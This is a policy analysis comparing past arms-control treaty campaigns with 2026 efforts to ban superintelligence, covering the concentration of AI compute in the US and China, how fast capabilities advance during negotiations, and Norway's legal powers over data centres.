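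The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in Australia in 2007. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than sixty years, so the campaign relied on survivors of the 1945 bombings and of nuclear tests, and on doctors who could explain why no health service would cope with a nuclear attack. Its national branches were particularly useful in allied countries. In the Netherlands, its partner PAX helped collect more than 40,000 signatures, enough to put the subject before parliament, which then told a reluctant government to attend the 2017 treaty negotiations. ICAN also wanted an explicit ban on financing nuclear weapons, but the final text does not contain one.

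The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, founded in 1995, brought more than 200 organisations to the Rome conference. It assigned teams to follow each part of the statute, and small delegations that couldn't attend every meeting used the teams' briefings. The Women's Caucus for Gender Justice, a coalition member, pressed governments to name sexual crimes individually. The statute lists rape, sexual slavery and forced pregnancy among the crimes the court can try, although the Vatican and several other delegations resisted including forced pregnancy. The coalition also counted governments' public positions on jurisdiction and published the results. These showed wide support for South Korea's proposal, but the final text adopted only part of it.

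All three campaigns continued after the negotiations ended. The ICBL set up Landmine Monitor, which has checked members' own reports against field research since 1999. ICAN's partners track what each state does about the nuclear ban, and the court's coalition examines candidates for judge and presses members to make arrests.

These campaigns mostly helped governments that already wanted a treaty to get a better one. They could do this because a host or the UN had convened negotiations. AI campaigners are still looking for negotiations to join. Canada's offer came four years after the ICBL was founded, and the UN mandate came almost ten years after ICAN was founded, so a lack of AI negotiations by 2026 does not yet mean the campaigners have failed.

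### The campaigns on frontier AI

| Campaign | Method | Who is behind it | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Open letter | More than 200 prominent people | An enforceable agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Open letter that anyone can sign | Public figures and more than 100,000 others | A prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support |
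| ControlAI | Private briefings for lawmakers | 9 to 15 staff in 2025 and early 2026 | A worldwide ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI (founded 2023) | Protests and volunteer lobbying | Volunteer groups in several countries | A treaty that pauses training of the most powerful models |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Open letter | Employees of AI companies | An international body, led by the United States, that would slow development |

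The signatories of the Red Lines call included ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). But the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* leaves governments to decide what the red lines should be, and it will almost certainly miss its deadline. On 23 November 2026, António Guterres was still urging states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The landmine deadline worked because a foreign minister who could host the signing set it, whereas no government took responsibility for the Red Lines deadline.

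The superintelligence statement drew support from across American politics. In the opinion piece *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, names Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. A *cheat sheet* for volunteer lobbyists claims more than 136,000 signatures. This support has not produced a law or a negotiation.

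ControlAI's results are easier to measure. Its British campaign began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, and by May 2026 it had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did most of this work through more than 160 meetings, and nearly half the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. Its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

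One comparison of campaigns concludes that ControlAI recruited lawmakers unusually fast for its size. This is probably right, but the same comparison suggests that recruitment does not predict legislation very well. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gathered 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years without getting its bill passed. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got Britain's Climate Change Act passed in three and a half years, with well over 100 staff and around 200,000 people writing to their MPs. The statement that ControlAI's 125 supporters signed also asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not for a ban.

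Fewer people signed when ControlAI asked for a ban. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They asked him to build "a coalition of the willing" and use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused to support the bill, though it is considering narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that bills of this type very rarely become law without government support.

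ControlAI also advised on an American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in late September, and it went to committee in both chambers, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* reported. The British and American bills would both require the government to seek a global treaty. In Canada, the country most likely to matter to a middle-power agreement, ControlAI claims the support of more than 30 lawmakers and says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings (ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* and its *2025 Impact report*).

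PauseAI has fewer results to show. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge. When the House of Commons debated AI safety that December, the MP who opened the debate thanked two PauseAI members for helping him prepare, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). Such help is a normal part of lobbying and can lead to more, but a general debate does not commit anyone to anything.

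The employees' letter may have had more influence. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* describes widespread support for it among industry insiders. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that companies should deliberately pace the growth of AI's capabilities, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced them, but that summer's security incidents had given the executives separate reasons to take this position. The letter also puts Washington, rather than middle powers, in charge. At a private meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy advocate said that worried laboratory staff wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, but this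 is second-hand testimony from an unnamed speaker.

### Thirteen years of Stop Killer Robots

Human Rights Watch and other groups, several of which had worked on the landmine campaign, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. They wanted a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Most of these weapons were still in development, so the campaign was trying to get governments to act early. The campaign is the closest precedent for one on frontier AI, and it has had much longer to succeed.

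Governments quickly took up the subject of autonomous weapons. They held their first talks in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum that had failed to ban landmines, and created a formal group of experts that began work in 2017. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party developing these weapons could block a proposal it disliked.

Campaigners then sought support at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later, by 166 to three with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Anews' *UN sees progress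 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

These majorities did not carry over to Geneva. Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. Russian objections to the procedure also forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026).

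The conference ended in a compromise early on 21 November. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because after more than a decade of talks governments have agreed to develop an instrument but not that it will be binding.

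No state appears to have moved to negotiate elsewhere. In May 2025, UN members held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York that were open to countries outside the CCW, but they had no mandate to draft a treaty. After the Geneva result, some observers and former military officials said states should be prepared to consider a new process outside the CCW, according to InfoCom. Austria, Belgium and Mexico, three of the seven countries behind the failed proposal, know how such a process works because they belonged to the core group on landmines. But the new mandate may make them more hesitant, because any government reluctant to leave in 2026 can say it should wait for the experts to finish in 2028. Governments didn't have that reason to wait in 1996, when the Geneva talks had plainly failed.

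The governments that support a weapons treaty are also mostly different from those leading on frontier AI. Of the seven, only Ireland signed the Call for Control at its launch. The campaigns overlap more than the governments do. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 superintelligence statement, helped sponsor a September forum where ministers asked for weapons negotiations to start in November (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

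### How the campaigns compare

**Victims.** Landmine survivors could tell ministers what had happened to them. Campaigners against nuclear weapons had elderly survivors, and supporters of the International Criminal Court could point to recent mass killings in Rwanda and Bosnia. AI has harmed people too, and families have sued AI companies over suicides, but a ban on superintelligence would not address those cases. Its supporters are asking governments to prevent a disaster that has not happened. Governments banned blinding laser weapons preemptively, but few armies had much to lose from that ban.

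**Simplicity.** Everybody could understand a demand to ban anti-personnel mines. Definitions of superintelligence differ, so a demand to ban it is less simple than it sounds. Sobel's bill covers systems that could disempower state authorities. The American bill covers AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. ControlAI's website defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which opposes the American bill, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The bill's temporary pause is much easier to apply, because it starts at 10²⁵ operations of training compute, but that number is hard to use as a slogan.

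The AI campaigns also disagree about what to ask for. Miotti argues that merely slowing AI development would not reduce the threat of extinction. By that standard, the employees' letter and Amodei's proposal look inadequate. The ICBL had similar disputes, but it entered the Oslo conference with one demand, a ban without exceptions.

**Expert agreement.** Surgeons did not dispute the injuries that landmines cause. In 1996, 15 retired American generals and admirals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible, which gave campaigners an answer when commanders objected. AI campaigners can cite some of the most respected researchers in the field, and more than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. These experts agree that advanced AI carries serious risks, but they agree much less on whether superintelligence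 is near or would escape human control, and the case for a ban depends on those questions.

Governments and foundations paid for much of the earlier campaigns' work. Norway, for instance, supported both the ICBL and ICAN. ControlAI's best-known backer is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who led Anthropic's first major funding round. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a partisan attack on the American bill, uses this connection to suggest hidden motives. It offers no evidence that Tallinn influenced the text, but campaigners who depend on a few wealthy people from the technology industry will probably keep facing this accusation.

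The AI industry has far better access to ministers than ControlAI does. According to lgonza, British records from October 2024 to December 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and roughly one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, but it suggests why the campaign could recruit so many of them without changing the government's position.

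AI campaigns have more support from industry than the earlier campaigns had. Landmine manufacturers did not ask governments to restrain them, and when Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies linked to mine components in 1997, only 17 promised to stop. But companies that support pacing frontier AI development do not necessarily support a ban, and a company that would accept a pause by everyone may still lobby against a treaty that binds only some of its competitors.

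AI campaigns have less support inside governments than the landmine campaign had. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, adopted the landmine campaign's goal, and Norway and Austria helped him achieve it. Norway and Finland have led on frontier AI, but their Call for Control does not ask for a slowdown. African delegations kept exceptions out of the landmine ban because their own people were losing limbs, but many poorer countries have other priorities for AI. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants supported keeping frontier models under human control, but they also asked for shared pools of AI chips and investment in the Global South (Xinhua). An AI treaty would probably need to offer these governments something similar to win their votes.

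### Did the incidents of 2026 supply what was missing?

Miotti thinks they can. He argues in his opinion piece that the Hugging Face hack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who warned that AI could kill everyone, alerted lawmakers to the danger and created an ideal opportunity for an international ban. The timing gives him some support. The hack became public in July, and by the end of September legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence and 22 leaders had endorsed the Call for Control, which cites incidents of this kind. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* also credits the hack with raising awareness among lawmakers, though it considers neither bill likely to pass.

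The incidents gave campaigners real events to cite instead of thought experiments. They also turned AI safety into a security issue. The Jakarta Post argues that this makes governments more willing to accept economic costs and less satisfied with voluntary promises.

But nobody died in the July incident, and its main victim was a technology company. Few voters will feel about it as they felt about a child in Angola who had lost a leg. A commentator quoted by Common Dreams says history suggests governments will do nothing until AI starts killing people. Companies can also fix the specific weakness an incident exposed and say they have dealt with the problem.

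Treating AI as a security issue may not help a treaty either. The landmine campaign succeeded partly because it made mines a humanitarian issue, which put foreign ministries in charge instead of defence ministries. Defence officials who see frontier AI as dangerous may conclude that their country needs more of it, as several European governments concluded about landmines after Russia invaded Ukraine.

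Even a deadly accident might not lead to a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned British MPs in September of a serious chance of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, according to Mynet. Governments adopted two treaties only five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. One requires countries to warn others about a nuclear accident and the other helps them assist each other, but neither limits which reactors a country may build.

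## What difference does it make that frontier AI is concentrated in two countries?

Most countries that might join an AI agreement without the United States and China have little frontier AI to give up, whereas countries that joined the landmine ban had mines to destroy. About 72 per cent of the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States, and about 10 per cent in China. Even if every other country joined and complied, the agreement would directly cover less than a fifth of that compute.

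### What the figures measure

The research institute Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates of where AI chips are and who owns them. The table's last column is what remains after subtracting the first two.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Location of large AI computing clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
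| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 24%, including other American companies |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing. The United States took 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful, so its share of computing power is much lower.

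Many people still quote the second row, which Epoch AI based on the known performance of large clusters. The dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers 500 machines. The two rows use different methods, so China's drop from 15 to 10 per cent does not show that it has lost ground. The EU had about 5 per cent in late 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues, and the Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India at 1.6 per cent.

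The third row is about chip owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle on the American side. Its Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The location and ownership of AI supply chain activities can differ widely. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, while its companies hold one. Liu and Turobov point out that neither connection on its own gives a government control.

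The companies that develop frontier models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so a rule for chip owners would apply to Amazon or Microsoft instead of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta as the five developers that probably have the most compute. All five belong to American companies, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain would bring more frontier research into an agreement than any other candidate.

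The United States and China also lead in counts of AI models, though the totals vary by source. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025, somewhat fewer than South Korea's science ministry counted. *Capability club*, from the European think tank ECFR, gives 2024 totals of 73 for the two countries together and 13 for everyone else. These counts give small and large models equal weight. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg weights models by training compute, and on that measure American and Chinese developers account for nearly all of the total.

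Investment is even more lopsided. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, although Brookings notes that the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed money. For comparison, the EU opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven large AI computing sites. It is offering up to €10 billion of public funding and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

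Model quality does not rise in proportion to spending. The Stanford report puts the best American models less than three percentage points ahead of the best Chinese ones. China therefore matters more to an agreement than its share of compute or investment suggests.

### The landmine conditions, applied to AI

A ban on anti-personnel mines could be simple because a mine has one purpose, but AI chips have many. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta uses much of its share to choose posts and advertisements for people's feeds. A treaty can't sensibly ban the chips, so it has to define which uses it restricts. Most of the governments writing that definition would have no domestic companies doing the restricted work.

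Most states lost little military strength when they gave up land mines. Members of an AI agreement would lose even less at first, because hardly any of them has its own frontier model. They value access to other countries' models, and ECFR argues that middle powers should make guaranteed access their priority, partly to protect themselves against cyberattacks. A government with no frontier model to give up can therefore still fear an agreement that annoys its supplier.

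Many landmine victims lived in countries that joined the landmine ban, and clearing the mines there made people safer. But if a frontier AI model causes a disaster in Canada or Kenya, the model will probably have come from an American or Chinese company. Canada could regulate Cohere, a Canadian AI company, perfectly and still be exposed to almost all of that danger.

Landmines were common even in the countries that joined the ban, but frontier compute is scarce in the countries that might join an AI agreement. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres have less combined computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, built for Anthropic. They found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

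Complying would again be easy for most members, but only because they do so little of the restricted work. The burden would fall on the few with serious ambitions. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans a cluster of about 27,500 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. France has Mistral, and Canada has just invested in Cohere. These members would add the most to the agreement by joining, and they would have the best reasons to ask for exceptions.

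In early 2026, ECFR thought that most middle powers had no interest in regulating AI together and preferred to promote innovation. The signatures on the Call for Control suggest that attitudes have since shifted, though signing it required almost nothing of governments.

### Coverage and leakage

Two quantities give a rough idea of what an agreement could achieve directly. Coverage is the share of the world's frontier compute under members' jurisdiction. Leakage is the share of the restricted activity that moves to places the agreement doesn't cover. Then:

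net restraint = coverage × (1 − leakage)

Suppose members have jurisdiction over 10 per cent of frontier compute, and half of the restricted activity moves to non-member countries. The agreement then restrains 10% × (1 − 0.5), or 5 per cent of the total. The other 95 per cent continues, including the 5 per cent that moved.

Assuming coverage of 10 per cent is probably generous. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5 per cent of AI compute, and other countries outside the United States and China about 11 per cent. A coalition would need all of Europe's compute and nearly half of the other countries' to reach 10 per cent. These figures are shares of all AI compute, and members' share of frontier compute could easily be smaller.

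The table below varies the assumptions. Its last two rows use the location of all AI compute as a crude stand-in for frontier compute.

| Agreement | Coverage | Leakage | Net restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle powers, as in the example | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| The same members, with no leakage | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Every country except the United States and China | 18% | 50% | 9% |
| The middle powers in the first row, plus the United States | 82% | 50% | 41% |

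The share of frontier AI that an agreement covers limits what it can achieve, so perfect enforcement by the middle powers alone would achieve less than a leaky agreement that included the United States. Leakage would probably also fall in the last row, since there would be fewer places outside the agreement to move to.

The formula assumes that members completely stop the activity they restrict. A duty to test models would slow training or make it safer without stopping it, so 5 per cent would overstate the restraint it achieves. The formula also leaves out influence on non-parties through stigma, market access or the supply of chipmaking equipment, and the case for a middle-power agreement depends heavily on that influence.

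Nobody can measure in advance how much AI activity an agreement would push to other countries, but the economics of data centres suggest that it could be a lot. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its value. They also estimate that a company should be willing to pay at least twice the normal American power price to open a year sooner. An agreement that added a year of approvals could therefore lead companies to build their next data centres elsewhere, even if its other rules were light. Existing data centres can't move, but developers can often rent compute in another country instead.

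Chinese customers get restricted compute despite American export controls. Chinese records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips. Chinese customers can also use chips that stay abroad, which Epoch AI says American rules generally permit, subject to some checks.

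Despite these leaks, the American controls appear to limit China. They can do so because the United States has influence over most of the supply, so it can lose a good deal and still restrict the rest. A coalition that starts with 10 per cent could not absorb similar losses.

An agreement with small coverage could become more valuable if Washington later imposed limits of its own. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank countries by how profitable a data centre would be there. When they add a one-year delay to American projects, the United States falls behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The Emirates, Finland and Canada signed the Call for Control. If those three already had rules in place, companies trying to escape American limits would find some of the best alternative sites closed. The same rules would do far less while the United States had no limits.

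### How far AI could advance while governments negotiate

The landmine ban is one of the faster large treaties. Lloyd Axworthy issued his challenge in October 1996, the signing ceremony followed about 14 months later, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999, about 29 months after the challenge. Anti-personnel mines changed little in that time, so the treaty's definition still fitted.

AI changes faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found a doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter test, in which models succeed 80 per cent of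 the time.

At one doubling every four months, 14 months contain 3.5 doublings and 29 months contain 7.25:

- **By signing:** 2^3.5, or about 11 times the original task length.
- **By entry into force:** 2^7.25, or about 150 times the original task length.

If a model could handle a 16-hour task when the negotiations were announced, its successors could do about a month of full-time work by the time the treaty was signed, and more than a year of work by the time it took effect.

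This illustrates the problem and is not a forecast, because the result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Over 29 months, the time horizon would grow about 18-fold at the slower rate and more than 900-fold at the faster one. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could properly check a claim about month-long work.

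Governments sometimes move faster than they did on landmines. They agreed on the Chernobyl treaties in five months, which would allow only about a 2.4-fold increase at a doubling time of four months. But a limit on AI training would be much harder to agree on.

Delay also reduces coverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued for 29 months, the total would grow about 18-fold, and members that began with 10 per cent and added no compute would end up with about 0.6 per cent. Most would keep building, but an agreement that restrains construction would cover a smaller share of the world's compute the more fully its members complied.

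If members pooled their compute to build frontier models, as Abecassis and colleagues propose, they would have more to restrain and, having paid for it, would probably be less willing to restrain it.

### Could concentration make an agreement easier?

Frontier AI is currently harder to make and hide than landmines because it depends on a few suppliers and very large data centers. Supporters of an agreement can therefore reasonably argue that concentration helps.

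Frontier AI is also concentrated in very few companies. Five American companies owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon use a much larger share of it. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the world total and reach about 80 per cent within five years.

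Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of total AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

The sites are also hard to hide, so outsiders can learn quite a lot about who has compute without either superpower's permission. In March 2025 the largest AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the largest American site's.

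Outside observers can learn much less about how a company uses its chips than about how many it has. Epoch AI's ownership data do not track use. An observer may know that a building holds 200,000 chips and still be unable to tell a prohibited training run from ordinary customer traffic. An inspector would need access to the company's records or machines to tell the difference, which in most cases requires the consent of the company or its government.

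Building the best models is also more concentrated than having access to good ones. According to Stanford HAI, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download an open model, so inspecting a few huge sites would not control the copies that people run elsewhere.

These limits would apply to any agreement, but a coalition without any of the leading companies has a more basic problem. Concentration mostly helps the government that has authority over those companies. Washington could regulate the main American developers with a single law, but it could just as easily shield them all from a foreign inspectorate. Having few actors also makes a deal between the United States and China easier to design, which fits the superpower-led agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues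 propose better than it fits a middle-power treaty.

Concentration can still help middle powers when they try to persuade companies. Emmanuel Macron could invite executives from several important developers to one meeting, which would have been impossible with the world's mine producers. The coalition can also agree on common tests, so that a company faces one set instead of twenty. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) similarly concluded that a UN plan to link separate AI initiatives couldn't bind the United States or China but could help other countries agree on shared safety baselines.

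Persuasion leaves each company free to refuse, and with so few companies, each refusal matters a great deal. Google, which did not sign the Paris text, owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. That is more than all the countries outside the United States and China host combined.

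## Can a state regulate a foreign-owned AI data centre on its own soil?

A state can apply its laws to a data centre on its territory, whoever owns it. An American company in Norway must obey Norwegian planning, energy and security laws, even though the United States never agreed to them. The International Criminal Court relies on the same principle when it tries citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed in member countries. But owners can move their computing work elsewhere, and few countries that might join an AI treaty have a large AI data centre in operation.

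### From planning permission to a stop order

Norway is a useful case because it launched the Call for Control with Finland and has recently tightened its data centre rules. The *Electronic Communications Act* (2024), translated into English by Nkom, the national communications authority, covers data centres anywhere in the country. It exempts the internal data centres of the armed forces and the police, but does not exempt foreign-owned data centres.

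**Planning and grid permits.** A host state can refuse permission to build a data centre. Stortinget's *Dokument 8:60 S (2025–2026) om konsesjonssystem for etablering av datasentre* relays lawmakers' complaint that Norwegian municipalities make this decision without national coordination. A state can also restrict a data centre's access to electricity, and governments have used this power more forcefully. On 9 November 2026, the Norwegian grid operator, Statnett, stopped reserving connections for new data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026). Denmark's energy agency, Energistyrelsen (2026), had concluded in February that grid companies could justify temporarily pausing their handling of connection requests.

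A state has much less power over a data centre's grid connection once the site is running. Since 1 July 2026, the Norwegian government has been able to move a customer up the connection queue for national security reasons, and other customers may lose capacity they had reserved. But it cannot use this power to take capacity that a data centre already uses, according to the law firm CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026).

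**Operating licences.** A licence could cover existing data centres as well as new ones. Norway does not have one yet, but the government aims to introduce a scheme (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*). The digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said it would apply to existing sites too (Qazinform, *Norway moves to license data centers as AI demand strains power grid*). On 3 December, five parties agreed to study a permit scheme, and parliament was due to take up their agreement on 11 December (Teige, 2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*). Ministers want to save electricity for hospitals, defence and other critical services. They have not presented the licence as a way to control dangerous AI models, though parliament could add conditions for that purpose.

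**Registration.** Norwegian data centre operators must register before they start. According to the regulator's slides, published by Datacenter Forum, the threshold for a company's own data centre is 0.5 megawatts (MW), and registration is "not an approval scheme". That threshold is low enough to cover any large AI site, but a useful register of AI clusters would also need to list the number and type of chips. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American companies to report very large clusters until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

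**Customer identification.** Since July 2026, Norwegian data centre operators have had to keep an up-to-date list of their customers and the location of each customer's equipment. Nkom, the security services and the police can demand information about particular customers under certain conditions, and operators that break these rules risk fines. The Norwegian government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway* says that foreign states have rented servers in Norway while posing as legitimate businesses. The list could also help an AI inspector find out which developer is using a data centre, unless the customer has rented its chips to someone else.

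The data centre provisions in Norway's act do not require reports of large training runs. The EU's AI Act comes closer. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks after training passes 10²⁵ operations or the developer learns that it will. But that duty arises from supplying the model in the EU, so a company that trained a model in Finland purely for internal use in America could fall outside it.

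**Inspection.** Norway's government can require security audits of data centres. These audits check whether a site can withstand break-ins and power cuts, but an AI inspector would want records of which jobs ran on which chips. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model directly, though this power again depends on where the developer supplies the model.

Under section 3-8 of the Norwegian act, the ministry can order a data centre operator to restrict the use of its services for reasons of "national security or other important societal interests". Operators must also impose restrictions themselves in an emergency that seriously threatens life, health or national security. The wording seems broad enough to cover a training run that the government considers dangerous. If the model had not yet harmed anyone, a company would probably challenge such an order in court, and the government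 would need good technical evidence to win.

Norway therefore already has some version of most of these powers. The main gaps are an operating licence, which it is considering, and a legal duty to tell the state about large training runs.

### What possible members host

Companies have announced a lot of AI capacity in these countries, but much of it does not work yet.

| Site | Owner or developer | Known customer | Planned | Working in late 2026 |
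|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (Emirati), with American partners | OpenAI is a partner | 1,000 MW | First 200 MW almost finished in October |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale (British) | Microsoft | 230 MW | None reported; 100 MW due in 2027 |
| Glomfjord, Norway | Nscale | Not named | 30 MW | 6.4 MW |
| Volta project, Norway | Volta, with Bitdeer | Reportedly Anthropic | 133 MW | None reported |
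| Loughton, Britain | Nscale | None since Microsoft left | 50 to 90 MW | None |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne (Singaporean) | Not named | Not available | 473 MW in April |

Stargate UAE is the largest of these projects. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes it as the first stage of a campus that could reach 5,000 MW, with later stages still only planned. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the first 200 MW were almost finished. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and the government has since been reworking the campus into a network of smaller sites with air defences.

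The plans for Narvik have also changed. OpenAI expected the site to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 (*Introducing Stargate Norway*). It never finalized a deal for the capacity, and Microsoft agreed to rent it instead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that Microsoft will start renting the latest batch of chips in 2027. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still names OpenAI as the customer, but Bloomberg's account of the failed talks is more convincing. He also reports that builders have contracts for 100 MW, less than half the original plan.

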